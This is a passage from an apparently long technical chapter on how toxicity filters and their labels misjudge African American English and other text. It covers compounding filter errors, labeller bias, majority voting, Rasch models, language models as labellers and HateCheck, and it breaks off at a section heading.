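A document has to pass every filter in the pipeline. Suppose three filters each keep 98% of harmless text in A and 90% in B, and that their mistakes are independent, so one filter's mistake on a document makes another's no more likely. The shares multiply:

A: 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941

B: 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.729

The three filters together keep 94.1% of harmless A text and 72.9% of harmless B text, so B's share of the harmless text falls from 2% to 1.56%.

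Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, proved a version of this multiplication rule for two-stage hiring, assuming that both stages treat the groups fairly by the same standard. Employers who choose interviewees by CV may reject people who would do the job well but never learned to write a good CV. A quality filter can similarly remove harmless but informal posts before they reach a toxicity filter. Bower and colleagues add that a later stage cannot necessarily repair an unfair first one. A developer could restore B's share by repeating B's surviving documents, but this would not recover the content of the deleted ones.

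Filters remove less harmless text when their mistakes overlap. If the three filters made exactly the same mistakes, 98% of harmless A text and 90% of harmless B text would remain. If their mistakes never overlapped, 94% and 70% would remain, so independence is close to the worst case. Partial overlap falls in between. For example, if two filters each wrongly flag 10 in every 100 harmless B documents and five of those are the same, 85 remain, compared with 81 if the mistakes are independent.

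Filters that share mistakes also miss the same toxic text. Three independent filters that each catch 60% of toxic B text would together leave 6.4% of it, while three identical filters would leave 40%.

Real filters agree more often than independent filters would, but they still flag different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran toxicity classifiers on the same web sentences, and each flagged fewer than 1% of them. If the classifiers were independent, each would also flag fewer than 1% of the sentences another had flagged. But Profanity Check, a tool once used to filter a large corpus called the Pile, flagged 35.8% of the sentences flagged by a classifier built with the FastText library. Applying both would have removed about 3,860 sentences, compared with 2,649 for the FastText classifier alone. The overlap includes sentences that both were right to flag, so it does not show how often they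 make the same mistakes.

Some pipelines combine filters in a single step. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) kept a document only if three small models, trained to rate quality, all scored it above a cutoff. At the stricter setting, each model passed about its top 30% of documents. About 2.7% of documents would pass all three if the models' scores were independent, and about 30% if the models were identical. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed any document that scored too low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which cut the corpus from 34.2 billion to 23.2 billion documents. The writing and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.69, so many documents probably failed on both.

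Language models increasingly do this grading, and their mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge made correlated errors, so using one to back up the other helped little. Neither study tested toxicity filters, but both give reason to doubt that filters built on language models make independent errors.

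### Grading the corpus with the same filter

Suppose the developer of the invented corpus runs the filter again, at the same threshold, on the 939,680 documents that remain. It flags none of them, because it has already removed everything above the threshold. Measured toxicity has fallen from 6.0% to zero, while true toxicity has fallen from 5% to about 1.1%. The remaining toxic documents number 10,200, all of a kind the filter misses. Part of the drop in measured toxicity comes from removing 20,520 harmless documents.

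The correction formula cannot recover the true toxicity rate after filtering. With the filter's original overall error rates, it gives −2.8%. On the remaining documents, the filter's actual true positive and false positive rates are both zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Finding the remaining toxic text requires human readers or an instrument that misses different kinds of text.

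When a model trains on this corpus, the only toxic text it learns from is text the filter missed. If the model imitates that text, the filter is likely to miss the imitation too. The model's measured toxicity may still be above zero, because it writes new text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that researchers used Perspective API both to filter training data and to score the resulting models.

Using another company's model as the grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

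### Errors that start in the labels

The invented example assumes that someone knows which documents are toxic, but developers have only labels. Suppose labellers missed 20% of toxic text in A and 40% in B, and wrongly labelled 2% of harmless text in A and 10% in B as toxic. A classifier that reproduced every label would have the same error rates as the one in the example, but it would show no errors when tested against those labels.

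*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) studies labels that are wrong at different rates for different groups. In one example, one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other's are wrong. Judged by these labels, the classifier catches half of the positive cases in each group, but it actually catches half (100 of 200) in the first group and two-thirds (200 of 300) in the second.

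They also give a formula for the hidden gap when a classifier has the same TPR and the same FPR in both groups according to the labels:

true gap in FPR = (apparent TPR − apparent FPR) × gap in the rate at which labellers call harmless items positive

The perfect imitator has an apparent TPR of 1 and an apparent FPR of 0, so the true gap between B and A is 10% minus 2%, or 8 percentage points. The formula assumes that the classifier's decision is independent of the true label once the recorded label is known. That holds for a perfect imitator but not in general. In the example with 200 and 300 positive cases, the equation behind the formula gives a TPR of 42% for the second group, but a direct count gives 67%.

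Forcing a classifier to treat groups equally according to faulty labels can make it less accurate for every group. Wang, Liu and Levy reversed 30% of the labels for women in a census dataset, then trained a classifier to have equal true positive rates for women and men. The requirement lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels had not been changed.

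Collecting more examples from the affected group does not necessarily help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that even when labels are only fairly weakly biased against a disadvantaged group, leaving the group out of the training data could serve it better than including it. For a toxicity classifier, this suggests checking the labels on African American English (AAE) text before adding more of it.

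### What moving the threshold can fix

Changing the threshold helps when a filter ranks documents well but scores one kind of text too high or too low. Li and colleagues found that a standard rule, which removes pages with less than 80% alphabetic characters, was discarding useful mathematics and science. They lowered the minimum to 26% and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules and go straight to the model-based filter.

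Moving a threshold doesn't change the ranking, so it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The table shows three thresholds for B in the invented corpus, with A unchanged. The middle row is the original filter, and the error rates in the other two rows are also invented.

| Threshold for B | Toxic text caught | Harmless text flagged | B's share of the filtered corpus | Toxic share of remaining B |
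|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30% | 2% | 2.05% | 3.6% |
| Original | 60% | 10% | 1.86% | 2.3% |
| Lower | 80% | 25% | 1.54% | 1.4% |

The higher threshold gives B the same false positive rate as A but leaves more toxic text in the dataset. The lower one catches as much toxic text as in A but removes a quarter of B's harmless text. No threshold in the table matches both of A's rates for B.

One open toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested has both problems. Its typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, but the threshold was 0.5 for both. It missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, and flagged 42% of harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could even out one of these differences, but the classifier needs better training more. Given one random hateful sentence and one random harmless sentence,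 it would score the hateful one higher only 53% of the time in French and 62% in Portuguese, where guessing would give 50%.

Developers who set a separate threshold for each group also depend on the accuracy of their labels. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) showed mathematically that errors in the data about a disadvantaged group generally shift the thresholds that a fairness rule selects.

Measured error rates also depend on the dialect classifier used to identify the group's documents. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of B documents and mistakes 2% of A documents for B. It is 97.8% accurate, but because A is so much larger, more than half of the documents it labels as B are really A. If its mistakes are unrelated to the toxicity filter's, an auditor will measure a false positive rate of 5.8% for B instead of the true 10%. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*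 (2026) found the same effect in pricing audits that inferred people's race from other data. The measured disparities shrank towards the majority group's result even when the inference was accurate overall.

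## Experiments on how toxicity labels are made and corrected

In 2019 two research teams found signs that labellers had misread African American English (AAE) in the best-known public collections of abusive tweets, and that classifiers trained on those labels had learned the same mistake. Most later attempts to correct toxicity labels start from these results, although the classifiers are long obsolete.

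### The 2019 studies

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, who are paid per small online task. The first had about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second had about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Neither collection included the writers' dialects, so the team estimated them with a program trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and census data about race.

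The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the first collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the second. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) The correlations with the two hate labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14. Labellers apparently mistook AAE for offensive or abusive language far more often than for hate speech.

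The team then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety the program associated with white users. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that labellers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of the AAE ones.

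The first classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the same collection in the same way and found that labellers had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion as toxic. This explains the higher accuracy, since a classifier that called every AAE tweet toxic would have scored 97%. Only 49 AAE tweets were labelled harmless, so the often-quoted 46% is probably based on about fifty tweets. The 26% from the second collection is better supported, because labellers there had marked only 71% of AAE tweets as toxic.

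In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested five collections, including the two that Sap's team used. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each and ran it on tweets by people who mostly used language associated with either Black or white Americans. The table shows one category from each collection.

| Collection | Who labelled it | Category | Flagged, Black-aligned | Flagged, white-aligned |
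|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | The researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, 2016 | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Crowdworkers, about half in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

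The activists' labels produced nearly as large a ratio as the crowdworkers', so commitment to anti-racism did not prevent the bias. Only the racism category in the oldest dataset clearly showed the opposite pattern, with the classifier labeling 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets as racist. Most of the racist examples in that dataset were anti-Muslim, and the classifier had little anti-Black abuse to learn from.

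These gaps in flagged rates could come from real differences in toxicity as well as from errors. To help separate the two, the team compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the 2018 collection labeled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. Among tweets with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which many African Americans use casually, the 2017 classifier labeled 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned ones as hateful. Most of the gaps shrank in these comparisons and a few reversed, so particular words explain part of the original difference.

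Davidson's team had no labels for the tweets it tested, so it could not calculate false positive rates. Sap's team could, but only by relying on labels it had reason to doubt. The team therefore added a check that did not depend on guessing dialect, using 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier gave tweets by African American users an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, and tweets by white users 13.5%. This gap is evidence of bias only if neither group's tweets are more toxic on average, which the team said it was assuming.

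Some of the error came from how the tweets were collected, before any were labelled. The tweets in the 2017 collection came from searches for words in Hatebase, an online list of hate terms. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* explains that some of these words are common in AAE, so the search returned too many AAE tweets, many of them containing those words. A classifier trained on the collection therefore had few examples of AAE without them.

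### Telling labellers about dialect

Sap and colleagues also ran a labelling experiment on 1,351 tweets from the two collections, balanced by dialect and category. They collected five new judgements of each tweet under three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The third group had to consider the author's likely race. All workers answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone.

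| AAE tweets | "Yes, offensive to me" | "Yes, could offend anyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| With likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| With likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

When "maybe" was counted as half, the average rating for whether a tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both groups that received extra information. For whether the tweet offended the labeller personally, only the race condition made a statistically significant difference. Since the tweets were identical, the original labels partly reflected the labellers' ignorance of who was speaking.

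The experiment does not show that the lower figures are correct. Three-quarters of the workers who reported their race were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the team acknowledged. Such an instruction could also lead labellers to excuse real abuse written in AAE. But it costs little, and a developer can add it to labelling guidelines without knowing anything about an author beyond the text. For a reply such as "She be killing it every damn time", a note that "be" marks a habit in AAE might be enough to keep labellers from marking it as toxic.

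### What labellers believe

The 2019 studies did not show which labellers were responsible. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked people in the United States to rate posts for offensiveness and racism, then measured their beliefs with questionnaires from social psychology. In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five anti-Black posts without slurs or swearing, five harmless AAE posts, and five posts with swearing but no hostility. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post.

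Participants' beliefs strongly predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts. In the first study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53), and those who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted rated them as less racist (−0.47). Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5).

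The links were much weaker for the AAE posts. In the first study, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of racism, and nothing the team measured predicted ratings of offensiveness. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, which is about a third for the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. The effects were somewhat clearer in the second study, whose AAE posts could also include swearing and reclaimed slurs. Conservatives and people with traditional values rated these posts as more offensive. For swearing alone, traditional values were the best predictor (0.25).

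The labellers' race made no detectable difference to their ratings of AAE in either study, although the team had expected white labellers to be harsher. This evidence is modest, because the first study had only about 83 Black participants and five AAE posts, and many Black Americans do not use AAE or disagree about when it is appropriate. But it undermines the simplest remedy, hiring more Black labellers and changing nothing else.

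The findings also suggest that labellers' racial attitudes explain much of why some of them fail to flag anti-Black posts, but little of why labellers flag AAE. The AAE errors may come more from unfamiliarity with the dialect, from swearing in the posts and from missing context, some of which the 2019 experiment supplied.

### Why majority votes hide the pattern

Dataset creators usually collect several judgements of each text and keep the majority label. This works well against random error. If each labeller independently wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in standard English, a majority vote of five flags only 0.9% of them, because at least three labellers must be wrong about the same post.

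If the same labellers each flag 40% of harmless AAE posts, majority voting lowers the rate only to 32%. A single labeller is four times as likely to flag a harmless AAE post as another harmless post, but the majority is 37 times as likely. If each labeller flagged 60% of harmless AAE posts, voting would raise the rate to 68%. Majority voting mainly removes rare mistakes, so it can make a dataset look cleaner while making its errors more unequal.

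The majority vote also discards the record of how labellers disagreed. A post that all five labellers found offensive gets the same label as one that only three did. If the two dissenters were the only labellers who knew the dialect, nobody using the dataset can find that out. High agreement would not show that a label is correct either, since labellers can all misread a post in the same way.

Replacing the general crowd with members of the group concerned changes the labels, but these labellers still disagree with one another. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and women labellers, mostly through professional networks in AI, to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. There were 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement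 and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.21 for a sexist one. Agreement on whether to report a post was only slightly higher when labellers were asked to assume that its author belonged to the group (0.18) than when they were asked to assume that the author was an outsider (0.15).

Only 21 people completed the task, without training, and the researchers had chosen posts that an automatic classifier scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. The low agreement may therefore partly reflect vague instructions. Interviews with seven of the labellers suggested a deeper reason: their views of these words depended on family, upbringing and personal history. For such posts, a majority label from six or nine people would poorly predict how another six or nine would vote.

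### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Relabelling a large dataset is expensive, so several teams tried to correct the classifier instead. Xia and colleagues used adversarial training, in which two parts of a system work against each other. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. From those numbers, a classifier predicts whether the tweet is toxic, and an adversary predicts whether it is in AAE. After ordinary training on the toxicity labels, two steps alternate. The adversary learns to detect the dialect, and then the encoder changes its numbers to defeat the adversary. In that second step, the encoder and classifier together minimise

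α × (error in predicting the toxicity label) + (1 − α) × (error in pushing the adversary's guess towards 0.5)

where 0.5 amounts to a coin toss. The researchers set α at 0.05, because larger values led the system to overfit its training data.

On the 2018 collection, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier labeled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the 2017 collection, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. That rise amounts to about two tweets, because the test set had only 49 harmless AAE tweets, but the classifier did no better on 20,000 other AAE tweets that the researchers assumed to be harmless. When nearly every AAE tweet in the training data is labeled toxic, a system has almost no examples of harmless ones to learn from.

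The method also removed only some of the dialect information. The adversary's accuracy at spotting AAE fell by only 6 to 10 percentage points on one collection and 2 to 5 on the other. Training for longer removed more dialect information, but accuracy on toxicity then dropped sharply. The labels tied toxicity to dialect, so a classifier with less dialect information could not reproduce them as well.

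### Changing the labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the 2018 collection to compare automated corrections with a small relabelling experiment. One correction trained the main classifier alongside a simple one that saw only the estimated dialect. The simple classifier accounted for whatever dialect could predict, so training put less pressure on the main one to learn it. The team discarded the simple classifier after training. Another correction trained only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify, since easy examples are more likely to reward shortcuts such as counting swear words.

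To relabel the tweets, the team used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite those labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the team changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or about 12%.

| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets flagged, white users | Tweets flagged, African American users | Ratio |
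|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Paired with dialect-only classifier | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| 954 labels changed | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Relabelling did best on both measures, even though it was crude and changed the labels of only about 1% of the dataset's 86,000 tweets. Training on the hardest third reduced false positives on AAE but increased the ratio between African American and white users, so it would have seemed successful in an audit of dialect alone. The data on users' race came from the same survey Sap's team used.

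Swearing was a harder problem than dialect. The uncorrected classifier flagged 64.7% of harmless tweets that contained swear words. A version of the paired method aimed at swearing cut this to 43.7%, but also lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%. None of the classifiers was good at recognising insults without swear words, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell".

Zhou and colleagues warned against using their relabelling method in practice. GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE, and when three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% of the changes on average. The method can remove a toxic label from a harmless AAE tweet, but it can't correct the labels of anti-Black posts that labellers marked as non-toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* linked this second kind of error much more closely to labellers' beliefs than the first. One of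 the classifiers that judged the rewritten tweets was also trained on the original labels, so it could repeat any labelling error that persisted after the rewriting.

The team thinks it would be better to have people who speak or study AAE do the labelling. That would cost more than a software correction, but the experiment suggests that a developer could start with the AAE texts labelled toxic instead of relabelling everything.

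### Separating the labeller from the text

A different repair keeps every judgement and estimates how strict each labeller is. It uses a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of pupils on one scale. Chris Kennedy and colleagues applied it to hate speech in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They had 11,143 crowdworkers answer ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting, dehumanising or a call for violence. The dataset covers 50,070 comments. For two neighbouring answers to a question, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is

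log(odds of the more hateful answer) = θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be to score highly on that question, α is the labeller's severity, and τ is the extra step between the two answers. Severity here means how hateful a comment must be before the labeller will say so. A "severe" labeller therefore flags less.

Suppose θ is 1 and δ and τ are both 0. On a yes-or-no question, a labeller with a severity of 0 has odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, of saying yes, and so says yes 73% of the time. A labeller with a severity of 2 has odds of e⁻¹ and says yes 27% of the time. An average of their answers would depend on which of them saw the comment. In the model, the difference is due to the labellers' severity, so the comment gets the same score either way. To make this possible, the researchers gave each labeller 20 ordinary comments and six from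 a shared reference set, so that overlapping judgements linked all the labellers.

The researchers reported a reliability of 94% for both the comment scores and the severity estimates. A language model trained to predict the ten answers reached a correlation of 0.84 with the final score. Jigsaw's toxicity score, which Jigsaw did not design for this scale, reached 0.66. A similar language model that predicted the final score directly also reached 0.84, so splitting the task into ten answers added almost no accuracy. The larger benefit of splitting it is that a developer can see which answers produced a high score.

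The basic model gives each labeller a single severity for all texts, which limits the errors it can correct. A labeller who is too quick to flag AAE and too slow to flag anti-Black posts can end up with an average severity, leaving both errors uncorrected. If most labellers misread AAE in the same way, the model cannot detect the shared error and adds it to θ, so the comments themselves appear more hateful.

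Researchers can extend the model to let severity vary with the kind of text. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) let it vary with the social group that a comment targets. An extension for dialect would need a reliable dialect label for each comment and many judgements from each labeller on each dialect, whereas Kennedy's workers rated only 26 comments each. It would also show only how labellers differ from one another. Detecting an error that they all share would require an outside standard, such as the judgement of people who know the dialect.

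### Keeping the disagreement

Sap and colleagues concluded that averaging judgements into a single toxic-or-not label is inadequate. They recommended publishing information about labellers' attitudes with the dataset, and training models to predict how judgements vary between individuals or between people with particular identities or beliefs. A classifier trained this way might estimate that 40% of readers would find a reply offensive and indicate which readers they are likely to be.

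This preserves information that a vote discards, but the proportions still depend on who did the labelling. If one labeller in ten knows AAE and only those labellers understand the praise for the singer, the dataset will record the reply as offensive to 90% of people. That figure is accurate for the pool of labellers but useless for describing the reply. The proportions are also coarse, because with five judgements per text, each labeller accounts for 20 percentage points.

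A filter has to keep or remove each page, so a developer still has to decide whose judgment counts. One option is to keep a text if most of the people it describes, or most people who share its dialect, would keep it. Another is to remove only texts that every group of readers finds toxic, which would leave in more of the abuse that readers disagree about. Keeping readers' separate labels lets a developer compare such rules and publish the choice, whereas a developer who merges the labels by majority vote makes that choice without stating it.

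### Language models as labellers

Developers now give much of this work to language models, which can label millions of texts for less than crowdworkers charge for thousands. The models learned from human writing and human judgements, so they could have inherited the same errors. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. Törnberg wrote 20 short frustrated or confrontational messages and 15 self-introductions, each in both standard English and AAE with the same content. The models answered yes-or-no questions about them.

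Of the 19 models, 18 labeled the AAE messages toxic more often than the standard English versions. The average gap was 9 percentage points, though Törnberg does not report how many of the individual gaps were statistically significant. All 19 rated the AAE messages angrier, by 15 points on average, and nine of those gaps were significant. The bias runs in the same direction as in the 2019 results, but its size is hard to compare. The 2019 results came from real tweets, whereas these messages were all confrontational and their AAE was produced by applying a list of grammatical features to standard sentences.

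Much larger gaps appeared in judgements that resemble quality filtering. The models rated the self-introductions as professional in tone 77 percentage points less often when they were in AAE, and rated the speaker as sounding educated 69 points less often. Llama 4 Maverick rated 94% of the standard versions as professional in tone and none of the AAE ones. A developer who uses a language model to keep well-written, professional text could lose more AAE than through a toxicity filter. Törnberg did not test filtering prompts, so the size of that loss is unknown.

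Names had much smaller effects than dialect. Models were 3 points more willing to hire people with typically Black names than people with white names, but 31 points less willing to hire people who wrote in AAE. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against the name-based discrimination that auditors usually look for, but left the response to dialect largely intact. A developer who checked a labelling model only by swapping names would therefore miss most of the bias.

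Other results are more favourable to language models. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), a study of model safety in Singapore's languages, GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 98.7% of the English sentences in HateCheck, a public set of constructed hateful and harmless examples. This is much better than older classifiers did, and shows that even a small model can usually recognise clear hostility. But GPT-4o-mini was also one of the 19 models that judged AAE angrier and less professional. A model can be accurate on a general test and still make a differential error on one dialect, as the 2017 tweets had already shown.

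*How AI Fails* (2025) ran toxic-bert, an older toxicity classifier that anyone can still download, on samples of 10,000 tweets. The classifier's average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English (AAE) and 0.15 for standard English, and its average score for identity-based hate was almost nine times as high for AAE. The samples contained different tweets in each dialect, so the gap may include real differences in content, but it closely resembles what researchers found six years earlier.

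Language models also differ from people in how hostile a text must be before they flag it. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the ten questions from Kennedy's study. The models ranked comments in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.92), but a comment had to be much more hostile before they said that it dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher severity, meaning that they flagged less (a correlation of 0.52). A developer who switches to a more capable model and keeps the old threshold may therefore remove less text of every kind, whether or not the new model is fairer to any dialect.

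The nine models mostly agreed with one another, even on questions where they used the answer scale inconsistently, so that "strongly agree" did not reliably indicate more than "agree". Polling several models is therefore a weak safeguard against this inconsistency.

After pretraining, developers also use reward models, which score possible answers, to teach a chatbot which replies people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American English (AAE) than for texts in mainstream white English. The reward models often scored the AAE version lower, and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in AAE. A developer who keeps AAE in the pretraining data could therefore still train the model to avoid it later.

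Errors in English labels can also spread to other languages. Sabadin and colleagues point out that the multilingual training data for recent guard models relies heavily on machine translation of English safety data. If labellers marked a harmless AAE sentence as toxic because of its dialect, the translation keeps that label even though the dialect may be lost. Someone reading only the translation would then be unable to explain the error.

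All of Törnberg's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Testing them would take little work, because it needs only a few dozen matched messages and a count of the models' labels. The test would be more convincing with messages written by AAE speakers than with sentences altered by rule. Adding anti-Black posts would show whether a model that flags the dialect less often has also become less likely to flag abuse of the people who speak it.

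## Tests of toxicity detectors on constructed sentences

Matched messages can test any toxicity detector, not just a language model. A tester can write two sentences that share a word but differ in meaning, such as "So good to see other queer families there" and an insult that uses "queer". A detector that relies on the word gives both sentences similar scores. A tester can also express the same hostility bluntly in one reply and indirectly in another. The first might say that certain families are unwelcome, and the second that the street was lovelier before they moved in. A detector that relies on openly hostile words flags only the blunt reply. The writer decides in advance what each sentence means, so these tests depend less on labellers who may misread a dialect.

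### Identity words

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tested a toxicity classifier at Jigsaw on constructed sentences. The classifier was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

The training data explained why. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so

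share of "gay" comments that are toxic = overall toxic share × (3% / 0.5%)

which is six times the overall share. In the team's test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At that rate, about 58% of comments containing "gay" would be toxic, and a classifier that treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity would be right more often than not. Testing it on more comments from the same source would reward the shortcut. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, while "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in them.

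To expose the shortcut, the team put identity words into templates such as "I hate all [identity]" and "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. One of the team's measures of bias adds up how far each word's false positive rate lies from the overall rate:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing the word t. A total of zero means that the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences equally often whichever word they contain.

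Dixon and colleagues also showed why testing each group separately can miss the problem. In an invented example, a classifier was tested separately on comments about tall, average and short people, and each time it scored toxic comments above harmless ones 93% of the time. When the team combined the three groups, the figure fell to 79%, because harmless comments about short people scored higher than many toxic comments about everyone else.

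To reduce the bias, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words to the training data. They assumed that these passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. Because toxic comments tended to be short, the team also balanced the examples by length. On the template sentences, the chance that a toxic sentence scored higher than a harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 94.6%, so the gain did not come from extra data alone. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

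Balancing therefore takes few resources and does little damage, but it removed only about a sixth of the ranking errors on the templates. It also works only for words that a developer knows to look for.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, extended the method to 29 kinds of sentence, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. They drew up a longer list from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, then kept the kinds they could test with short, unambiguous English texts. Most of the harmless sentences closely resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". The team dropped any sentence that fewer than four of five trained annotators labelled as intended, along with others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

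They tested four systems. Two were copies of BERT, an early language model, trained on the 2017 and 2018 tweet collections in which the 2019 studies had found dialect bias. The other two were commercial: Perspective API, using its score for attacks on identity, and SiftNinja, a moderation service. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system classified correctly.

| Kind of sentence | Cases | BERT, 2017 tweets | BERT, 2018 tweets | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
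|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless reclaimed slurs | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hateful slurs | 144 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmless negation ("No [group] deserves to die") | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Criticism that quotes hate | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Implicit hate | 140 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |

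All four systems let harmless swearing pass, but they flagged most reclaimed slurs. SiftNinja's good results on negation and quotation mean little, because it caught only 9% of hateful sentences overall.

The two BERT models differed in how they handled individual slurs, probably because of their training data. The model trained on 2017 tweets classified as non-hateful 17 of 19 sentences with a reclaimed form of the n-word and none of 15 with "queer". The model trained on 2018 tweets did so for none of the n-word sentences and 11 of the 15 with "queer". Röttger's team counted tweets labelled "offensive" as non-hateful, and labellers of the 2017 collection had put a great deal of AAE in that category. The first model's training data therefore probably included many tweets that contained the n-word and were marked as non-hateful, which would explain its results for that word.

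Newer language models do much better on the set as a whole. GPT-4o-mini scored 98.7% in 2025. But only 81 of the 3,728 sentences contain reclaimed slurs, so a model that got 40 of them wrong and everything else right would still score 98.9%.

### Reclaimed slurs and the speaker

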